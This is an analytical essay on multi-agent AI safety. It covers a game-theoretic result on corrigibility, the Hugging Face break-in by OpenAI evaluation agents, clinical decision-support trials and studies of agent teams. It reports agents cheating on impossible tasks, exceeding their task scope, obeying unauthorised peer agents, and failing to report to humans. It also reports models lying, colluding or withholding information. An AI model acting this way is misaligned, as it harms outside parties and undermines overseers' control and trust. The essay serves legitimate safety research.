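*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that two agents can each be corrigible alone, meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off, but lose this property together. This partly answers the complaint about flawed agents, because the proof starts with agents that accept human control when alone.

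In the version with a single agent, the agent can act immediately, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much good or harm the action would do. The person knows the action's true value but sometimes makes mistakes. The agent is corrigible if

value of waiting ≥ the larger of the value of acting and the value of switching off

where each value is what the agent expects on average. Waiting is attractive because the person will usually stop a harmful action, but it has a cost because the person may also stop a good one.

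Agrawal and colleagues assume that the person approves an action worth u with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1). The number β measures how prone the person is to mistakes. If β is 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

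|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

It waits if its uncertainty is high enough. For example, when σ and β are both 1, it waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

In the two-agent version, one human oversees two agents that choose at the same time and cannot communicate, though each knows what the other believes. The agents and the overseer all receive the same payoff, so the agents differ only in their beliefs, not in their interests. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, corrigibility carries over, and each agent is willing to wait whatever the other does. But Agrawal and colleagues prove that for some other ways of combining the values, two individually corrigible agents may no longer settle on waiting.

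In the paper's example, a marketing manager oversees two agents, each with an advertising campaign to launch. If both campaigns run, A's gets 40% of the budget and B's gets 60%, so their joint value is 0.4 times the value of A's campaign plus 0.6 times the value of B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β both equal to 1. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, each agent would wait for approval if the other had switched off. The table lists A's expected value first, then B's.

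| | B launches | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| A waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| A switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If B launches, A does best by launching too, since −0.10 is better than −0.18 or −0.48. B also does best by launching if A launches. Both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent could do better by changing its own choice, so both launch without approval, even though each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

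Each agent launches because it expects the other's campaign to lose money, and waiting would let the manager run only that one. Once B has launched, A considers only the difference its own campaign would make, which is 0.4 times the value of A's campaign minus 0.4 times the value of B's. This difference has an average of 0.384 and a variance (σ²) of 0.32, so A would wait only if the average were no higher than 0.16. Sharing the budget has reduced A's uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

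The theorem proves only that such cases exist, but Agrawal and colleagues also report finding them for several other ways of combining values, and they regard the simple sum as the exception. The example depends on a manager who makes mistakes, because waiting could never leave either agent worse off if the manager always chose the best available option. It also depends on the agents being able to launch a campaign without permission, so a company could solve the problem without any retraining by giving only the manager access to the launch button.

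Whether communication would help depends on the payoffs. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems respond to a cyber threat. Each country gets 6 if both systems wait and 3 if both act. Neither system would gain by breaking an agreement to wait, so a credible assurance might be enough to make both wait. In the advertising example, A would gain slightly by breaking such an agreement, because it gets 0.41 if it launches while B waits and 0.39 if both wait.

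These agents wait only when they expect waiting to produce a better result. To avoid the problem, a developer could also try to build an agent that values the off switch for its own sake. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of objectives that guarantee corrigibility in a related game with a single agent. An agent with these objectives would probably not bypass its manager for a slightly better campaign, although the guarantee would need to be extended to groups. Relying on expected benefits is risky even with a single agent. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines a similar model, in which an agent learns what a person wants, and finds that small changes can stop the agent from being corrigible, such as letting the person make mistakes or attaching a penalty to the person's feedback.

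The sceptic can therefore still hope for a better design. But the result shows that agents who share their overseer's goal, and who would each be willing to wait when alone, may be unwilling to wait together. A theorem can't show whether language models weigh their choices in anything like this way.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were disposed to do

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a task from a set called ExploitGym, attacking a program through one specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The evaluator METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began leaving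 one another messages in a shared software store, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored.

The agents' own dispositions were a large part of the cause. Many had tasks impossible to complete in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat instead of stopping. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the hidden text, but they believed that a grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

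The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were "doing it", then concluded, "We should continue." METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling a human about the hacking or cheating, but none did. Some thought reporting wasn't their job. Others saw no way to reach a person, although they didn't look for one, and a few raised their concerns on the message board instead.

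These were mostly failures of priority, though the unanswered question played a small part. Better training could have helped, and some agents did behave better. One saw what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" and declined to join in. In another exchange, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and a second agent vetoed the idea as manipulation. The objection was sound, but it was odd to object to the email when the group was already in the middle of a break-in.

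OpenAI's training may have encouraged the cheating. The company found that attempts to probe the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also reports that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

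### How the agents learned to follow one another

OpenAI also trains some agents to delegate work and communicate with one another. It believes the unauthorised messages began when agents carried this habit into tasks they were supposed to do alone. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinator played an important part in making them defer to other agents.

The transcripts contain examples of agents deferring to other agents. One agent decided that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first agent treated the message as authorisation. Other agents, one of which reasoned "We should obey collective," agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing the test.

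*Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. The hesitant agent behaved submissively by taking instructions from a colleague that had no authority over it, and this helped an attack to spread. The same willingness to take instructions would have been useful in an ordinary team with a legitimate coordinator.

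OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This may well help, but distrust can also cause problems. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of a later model. A developer therefore has to teach a model whom to trust, which depends on who has authority in a particular organisation.

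### How OpenAI ran the evaluation

OpenAI ran the evaluation with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to learn what the models could do. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting similar tasks. Running the model with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT could reduce that rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had not turned on its monitors that read a model's reasoning for these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

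People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity brought down the software store, and the security staff who rebuilt it accidentally wiped the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the evaluations resumed. According to The Next Web, an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gives a similar account of missed signals.

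Sociotechnical theory fits this part of the incident best. Some of the people who had noticed the variance were not among those deciding whether to restart the work. The staff who rebuilt the store did not know what another team had seen in May, and no change to the model would have fixed that. OpenAI's remedies include clearer rules about when to raise a concern, which team must respond and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

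### Why the break-in is not a clean example

A failure counts as deployment-level only if the model behaves well when it does the same task alone. Nobody has shown this for the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI did not intend to release that model and described it as "trained to be highly persistent", according to CyberScoop. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without some of its usual protections. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group may have made its members behave worse, but they were probably misbehaving before they joined.

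METR believes that the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone. If so, working together made them more capable, but this doesn't show that it made them more willing to do harm. To test that fairly, researchers could give the same impossible tasks and the same access to agents that can communicate and agents that can't, then count how many in each group attack an outside company.

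OpenAI's hundredfold figure comes closer to a controlled comparison, since it suggests that a model's surroundings can greatly change what it does. But it concerns instructions and software, not how agents divide their work, and it is the company's own figure. Working out how much the training contributed would be even harder. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR wants for such cases, including being able to run the models involved and experiments that leave out parts of the training data. METR could not run the main model in this investigation. It also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the transcripts, so its counts are approximate.

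The break-in is better evidence that a flawed model and a poorly run evaluation can worsen each other's effects. The missed warnings would have mattered much less if the agents had stopped when their tasks proved impossible. If somebody had acted on the warnings, the agents' willingness to cheat might not have affected anything outside OpenAI's test.

### Who gets the blame

After a failure with several causes, blame often falls on whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame, even if they had little control over what happened, and so protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island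 nuclear plant, where attention fell on the operators although the information they had in the control room was confusing.

The lender could easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose it asks a compliance officer to approve every campaign, but shows the officer the finished advert without the list of districts or the price of the standard loan. When a newspaper exposes the difference in prices, the lender can point to the officer's signature. The officer may deserve some criticism for not asking questions, but if the lender dismissed the officer, the replacement would lack the same information. Adding the officer to the process might have done little except give the lender somebody to blame.

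A developer can also use an organisational explanation to avoid blame for its model. If the model ignored an obvious risk, the developer could say that the customer had written a poor ticket, set the wrong permissions or failed to supervise it. Even if these claims were true, the model would still need correcting. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI acknowledged faults in its models as well as in its safeguards and procedures. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* nevertheless criticises the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for revealing nothing about how its own staff had reasoned. Better monitoring and clearer rules were sensible responses, but they would not make an agent stop of its own accord.

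Großmann argues that handing a task to an AI system should not remove anyone's responsibility, and that those who deploy agents or give them resources should remain identifiable and accountable. This seems right, and it doesn't have to excuse developers. The developer can change what a model prioritises and how readily it asks questions, while the lender can change who answers those questions and which manager's instructions prevail. Both can be at fault for the same advert, since holding one responsible doesn't make the other less responsible.

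Proving who did what may be the harder problem. LaCroix borrows the term non-verifiability from economics, where it describes cases in which two parties may both have seen what happened but can't prove it to a third, such as a court. If the lender's records show that the advert writer asked about cheaper loans and nobody replied, the lender can't reasonably blame the model. Nor can the developer reasonably blame the ticket if the records show that the agent had both prices and the population figures and raised no concern. If the lender kept only the finished advert and the compliance officer's signature, the officer is the only person whose part in the decision anyone can prove.

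## Does reorganising the work prevent the failures?

Better records would show who was at fault for the lender's prices but wouldn't make them fairer. To do that, the lender could reorganise the work. This would also be the strongest test of sociotechnical theory, because if the organisation causes a failure, changing it while keeping the same model should remove the failure. Researchers have shown that such changes can greatly affect how well people and models perform, but few have measured whether those changes stop models from breaching their specifications. In Nairobi, an AI assistant seemed to prevent more medical errors once managers actively supported the clinicians using it, although its software had also improved. In agent teams, explicit rules and small incentives helped some models a lot and others hardly at all. When one agent already does a job well, the evidence favours not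 dividing the work.

A single successful reorganisation doesn't necessarily show what caused the failures, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. The letting agency might catch more gas warnings by hiring a second supervisor, even though the booking form caused the loss. A failed reorganisation is also hard to interpret unless researchers said beforehand which arrangement they expected to succeed.

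### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer instead of a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes for mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that one officer, Njeri, credits the tool with helping her detect a heart defect in a baby who she says would otherwise have gone home. A specialist later confirmed the defect.

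The first version, introduced in February 2024, had less effect than the quality of its advice would suggest. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda's reviewers found no unsafe advice in 100 cases, but found many cases in which clinicians had ignored correct and useful advice.

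Penda then redesigned the tool to run automatically whenever a clinician finished a section of the patient's record. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician can choose to read. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can still leave the decision unchanged. Penda had also considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The redesign followed Cherns's principle of controlling a variance close to where it arises.

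Penda tested the new version in 15 clinics by randomly giving it to about half the clinicians in each. In all, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 worked without it. The study covered almost 40,000 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025, and 108 doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the records of 5,666 of them. In the first month, clinicians received training but no further encouragement. Penda began what it called active deployment in March. The table shows how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than their colleagues without it.

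| Type of error | First month | With active support |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% fewer | 31.8% fewer |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% fewer | 10.3% fewer |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% fewer | 16.0% fewer |
| Treatment | 4.3% fewer | 12.7% fewer |

These are relative reductions. They imply that in the later period, about 49% of visits had a treatment error with the tool and 57% without it.

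As part of active support, respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached the others, while managers tracked how often visits ended with a red warning unresolved and told each clinician how their rate compared with their colleagues'. Managers also found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the warnings came too late. Penda coached these clinicians to write during the visit. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the other group, where the tool ran without displaying anything, the share stayed at about 40%.

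### Was it the support or the software?

This result seems to support sociotechnical theory, since the model was GPT-4o throughout, but software changes and practice might each explain part of the improvement. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that warnings were arriving too slowly to be useful. During the first month, engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds, and the team adjusted the tool's instructions to avoid needless alerts. The clinicians had also had a month's practice by March.

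Chance could also explain some of it, because the plausible ranges for the two periods overlap in all four categories, and the reduction in testing errors became slightly smaller. Penda could have separated the causes by giving every clinician the finished software and randomly choosing which ones to coach. Fast software and timely notes may have been useless without each other, as a believer in joint optimisation might argue, but the study didn't test each change alone.

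The doctors also rated written records, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the records more than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

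Ranking clinicians by their unresolved warnings could lead them to type whatever makes a warning disappear, much as fillers in Durham concentrated on tons. There is some evidence against this, since the doctors who reviewed the visits found fewer errors even though they did not see the warnings. They also found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with a green tick.

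### A follow-up trial without the extra support

Penda's clinics then took part in a more rigorous trial from April to July 2025, and the results came out in 2026. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

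Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might therefore have helped a little or not at all. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

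Clinicians in this trial faced no extra incentives or enforcement to use the tool. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

The trial cannot show whether a good tool failed because managers had stopped supporting its users, since it did not compare clinicians who had support with clinicians who didn't. Its main outcome was also much harder to improve than the ratings in the earlier study, and the trial began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the group without the tool had probably learned from it already. The panel still rated the treatment plans of clinicians with the tool more highly, so that benefit did not require a continuing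 campaign.

The two studies concern the loss that occurs when a model gives good advice and people do not act on it. Neither measured whether GPT-4o followed a behaviour specification.

### Agents that keep facts to themselves

Researchers can separate causes more cleanly in agent teams. For *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) designed a game in which agents lose nothing by helping each other. Ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and have two tasks, each needing four pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Agents can request pieces, send copies and submit finished tasks without penalty, and their instructions are to maximise the group's revenue. A program that always asks, always answers and submits at once completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

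Agents could score low because they won't share or because they play badly. To find out which, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system made all the requests, an agent mainly had to answer them, so a low score suggested that it was unwilling to cooperate. When the system answered every request truthfully, an agent only had to ask for the right pieces and submit its work, so a low score suggested incompetence.

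They also tried two remedies without automation. One was an explicit protocol instructing agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The other gave the sender a bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of the value of a task. The scores below are percentages of the 204 tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the reported changes.

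| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did almost perfectly when others' answers were guaranteed, but very badly when it had to provide the answers. In 39% of its private reasoning, o3 planned to withhold information or use it to bargain, and it called one piece "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and withholding gained it nothing. The bonus nearly tripled o3's score.

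The remedies match the diagnoses less closely for the other models. GPT-5-mini also seemed unwilling to share, yet the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. GPT-4.1-mini had the clearest competence problem, and neither remedy got it above 10%. The diagnosis may also be imperfect. A related model, o3-mini, answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game and scored 50%, but it scored only 17% when the system made the requests automatically. The large number of automatic requests may have changed how the agents behaved, in which case that test did not measure willingness alone.

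The coal studies don't show whether a measure can affect a model the way a piece rate affected a cutterman. The sharing bonus suggests that a measure can affect some models this way. Although the bonus was only a number in a game, it changed what o3 did far more than an instruction to help the group did. But these models date from 2025, and Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the bonus.

An explicit protocol might not have saved the man on the ventilator. The electricity company's programmer did not know the register existed, so it could not have requested it, and a colleague told to "send what others request" would not have sent it. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) objects more broadly that fixed protocols are too rigid for the variety of situations agents will meet outside a laboratory. A rule telling the planner to pass on every safeguard in the original request would come closer to solving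 the company's problem, provided the request mentioned the relevant one.

### When one agent is better than several

A company can also avoid bad handovers by giving the whole task to one agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure. They kept the prompts, tools and total computation the same. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), describes the individual tasks.

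In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, because its members could examine news and company filings at the same time. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. The single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. One team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although they could all already see the inventory, and used up its budget on messages.

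A lone agent's performance was the best predictor of whether a team would help. Once a lone agent succeeded at more than about 45% of a set of tasks, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This rule held for 94% of the combinations on two further sets of tasks, one in software engineering and one in running commands on a computer. Kim and colleagues present it as a practical guide, not a universal law. Their full statistical model, which includes several measures of coordination, explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

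Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* likewise reports that leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two shared the work. If the 45% rule continues to hold, companies will have less reason to use teams of agents as models improve. But newer models may also get better at working together, and the newest models Kim and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

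All of this concerns performance, and few experiments compare how well lone agents and teams keep to a specification. In those by Shen and colleagues, giving the whole job to one agent avoided a large loss with Claude Opus 4.1 and, on most tasks, a much smaller one with Opus 4.5. But Ying and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out fewer hazardous requests when it could delegate them to a copy of itself, so using one agent isn't always safer. A company that follows the 45% rule will also use teams mainly for jobs that a lone agent usually fails, and for those jobs it has no good lone performance to compare the team's behaviour with.

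### Letting agents choose their own roles

Jobs that are too large for one agent have to be divided among several. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested something close to responsible autonomy in an experiment with 25,000 tasks and teams of 4 to 256 agents. The agents worked in a fixed order but chose their own roles. This arrangement did 14% better than central coordination and 44% better than leaving agents to organise everything themselves.

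Less capable models, by contrast, did better under a rigid structure. This supports joint optimisation better than the coal studies do, because the best organisation depended on the model. A company that upgrades its model may therefore need to reorganise the team as well. However, the result is about the quality of the work and doesn't show whether the agents followed any safeguards.

A team can also become better coordinated without becoming more successful. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2026) asked groups of ten agents to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, and after each round they learned only whether their total was too high or too low. If the target is 55, the total is too low when everyone guesses 5 and too high when everyone guesses 6, so the agents have to make different guesses to succeed.

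Giving each agent a personality and asking it to think about what the others might do produced stable, distinct roles. Without the second instruction, groups tended to swing back and forth. Success rates were nevertheless similar in all three versions of the experiment. Riedl found that groups performed better when their members shared an aim but contributed different things, so coordination was still relevant. But a manager who judged a team by how well its members seemed to work together could easily mistake a change in how they interacted for better performance.

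### Remedies from the mines and how far anyone has tested them

The composite team in Durham was responsible for the whole cycle, and its members could raise a problem with workmates who shared their earnings. A company that uses agents has to set up such arrangements deliberately. The table applies the possible remedies to the electricity company. "Safeguards" here means either following a specification or avoiding a harm it was meant to prevent.

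| Remedy | What the company would do | Evidence on performance | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for the whole task | Tell every agent that it answers for the final list, and show it the whole request | Self-chosen roles helped capable models | Tested in part, with no reliable benefit |
| Constraints in every sub-task | Put the rule about medical equipment on every ticket | Rules about sharing helped some models | Tested only in combination with a safety lead, which helped |
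| A named person who must answer concerns | Make one manager reply whenever an agent asks about vulnerable customers | None | In use at OpenAI, but without a published comparison |
| Authority to stop | Let the reviewer halt the launch | None | Tested for single commands, only proposed for whole jobs |
| Undivided work | Give the whole job to one agent | Helped on some tasks and harmed on others | Helped Opus 4.1 a lot, and Opus 4.5 much less on most tasks |

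The evidence on whole-task responsibility and shared constraints comes mainly from the software teams of Srinivasan and colleagues. Their most successful arrangement combined a written safety specification with a coder in charge of safety, so we can't tell how much the written constraints helped on their own. Shen and colleagues suggest monitoring agents and constraints set for the whole organisation, but leave both to future research.

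Requiring someone to answer concerns remains almost untested, although it addresses the failure that better training can do least to fix. OpenAI's new rules after the break-in at Hugging Face specify which team must respond and who can stop a run. The rules seem sensible, but pointless questions could still overwhelm the person responsible, as they might at the lender. A trial could compare agent teams that have a person who must reply with teams that have an inbox nobody has to read.

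Anthropic's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands planted in its experiment, which is good evidence that the power to refuse a single action helps. In *From Replacement to Orchestration*, Boussaid, Heemskerk and colleagues (2026) propose going further in corporate research. They would give each agent a budget of time, money, computing and risk, and require a person to step in when it runs out. Separate auditing agents would watch for breaches. The proposal draws explicitly on sociotechnical theory, but it rests on scenarios, published cases and four interviews, and three of the four interviewees are also co-authors. Nobody has yet compared teams with and without such budgets.

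### Different organisations and extra checkers

These studies bear on two of the theory's predictions. One is that the same model will give different results in different organisations. The evidence for this is now strong for performance, because Kim and colleagues found large differences that remained when every arrangement had the same amount of computing. The differences may come more from how information is shared than from how responsibility is divided, since a lone agent keeps everything it has learned in one place, while a team has to compress it into messages. Sociotechnical theorists would accept either explanation, but a company would need to know which applied before choosing a remedy.

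Putting Opus 4.1 into a team greatly affected adherence to a specification, but changing the team's structure had little effect in the 90 consultancies. Nobody has yet found a general way of organising a team that reliably gets it to do what a lone model would have done.

The other prediction is that single-purpose checkers help less than members with overlapping knowledge. Srinivasan and colleagues' results support this, since none of their six arrangements of reviewers closed the gap in safety. Anthropic's automated check counts against the prediction, because it had one job and did it far better than the people it replaced. Penda's tool also has one job and seems to have reduced errors. Kim and colleagues estimated that mistakes and failed coordination multiplied the work about 17-fold in teams whose members worked separately, but only about fourfold where a coordinator checked the results.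 However, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a lone agent.

The successful checkers had access to evidence of the mistake, which the software reviewers often lacked. A dangerous command usually looks dangerous by itself. Penda's tool read the notes on the whole visit, though it could not detect a symptom the clinician had never typed. A reviewer with only a ticket about ranking accounts has no such evidence. This suggests that what a checker can see matters more than how many jobs it has, which is close to the original prediction but not the same. None of these studies compared extra reviewers with better-informed team members on the same budget.

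## How can an evaluation test the whole deployment?

The information a checker can see depends on its deployment, so an evaluator has to test the model together with the tickets, colleagues and managers it will work with. Published evaluations rarely do this. Most examine a model alone or with one user, and system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain few tests of agents working as a team. Sociotechnical theory suggests running the same cases through two models and two organisations, or planting mistakes in the work to see whether anyone corrects them. Both methods are already practical for teams of agents. They are harder to use when people do part of the work, because evaluators then need many separate workplaces, and the companies that deploy AI hold most of the data.

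### Three layers of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing AI at three layers. For the risk that a model spreads false information, tests at the capability layer measure how often the model states falsehoods. At the human-interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe them, and whether labelling the text as machine-written makes a difference. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on a wider system, such as falling trust in the news.

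Weidinger and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, took this reasoning from safety engineering. Engineers used to examine how each component could fail, then add up the results to assess the whole system. Following the engineer Nancy Leveson, the researchers argue that this does not work when people and software can interact in many ways. They also collected the safety evaluations of generative AI that they knew of by October 2023. Most tested the capability layer, and few tested human interaction or systemic impact. The survey would not have included companies' private tests, and the field has changed a good deal in the three years since.

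An organisation has no obvious place in this scheme. The human-interaction layer is mainly about a person and an AI system, while the systemic layer is mainly about society, the economy and the environment. Weidinger and colleagues allow the systemic layer to include a setting as small as a clinic, but a researcher could study users at one layer and the labour market at the other without examining how a planner's ticket reaches a programmer.

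### NIST's tests with scripts, attackers and ordinary users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining three levels of testing in a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes them. Model testing uses a fixed set of prompts to confirm what an application can do. In red teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they normally would.

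*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were harmless substitutes for riskier ones. For example, a television guide that had to avoid spoilers stood in for a system that holds private information. Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers using what *Branching Out* (2025) calls a measurement tree, in which narrow scores feed into broader ones. NIST (2025) gives the following example scores, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier.

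| Test | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each column covers a different application and task, so the columns can't be compared with one another. Within a column, though, the results differ between tests. The model test alone would have made the television guide look safer than it was in ordinary use, and the meal planner look riskier. The prompts may explain part of this. The meal planner's script had eight requests about a barbecue, including one for a guest with coeliac disease and one that asked for the food "the more raw, the better", whereas field testers planned meals to suit themselves. Both the people and the requests changed between tests, so it's impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

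The result also depended on who judged the conversation. In the field test of the meal planner, the annotators' labels gave a risk score of 3.56 and the users' own answers gave 2.03. For the television guide, the users' score was higher, at 5.00 against 3.58. Users can't report a mistake in a questionnaire if they never noticed it. Annotators also had trouble when NIST first asked them whether an application had broken its rules, and could not decide in 111 of the 741 judgments on that question.

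Each session paired one tester with one application, so ARIA had no colleagues, handovers or managers to test. NIST says the field tests take place in "pseudo-real world conditions" and warns in its *ARIA Program Overview* that the programme is not meant for oversight or certification. ARIA's latest publication, from September 2026, is a NIST manual on how to plan this kind of evaluation.

One newer NIST project tests models on data that their developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Another, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is a draft method that organisations can use to design assessments around their own goals, and it covers systems of agents. The second project is closer to what a deploying company needs, but the company still has to decide what to compare.

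### How far system cards cover teams

In August 2026 Anderson could find only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation in system cards: basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, the simulation of competing businesses. The agentic safety tests that Anthropic summarises for Opus 5 concern misuse, influence campaigns and prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

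OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a week after Anderson's article, goes further, with sections on misaligned behaviour in realistic work environments and on unintended communication between agents, including how a model responds to messages from outside agents. OpenAI also tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment with traffic from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent. These are sensible additions after the break-in at Hugging Face. But unintended communication is a different problem from the one in the electricity company, where the agents were supposed to communicate and left something out.

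Developers often test a model without some of the protections it will have in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Testing without safeguards is a good way to find a model's weaknesses, but the resulting refusal rate doesn't describe the product that customers receive. It is an even poorer description of a company that builds a team from that product.

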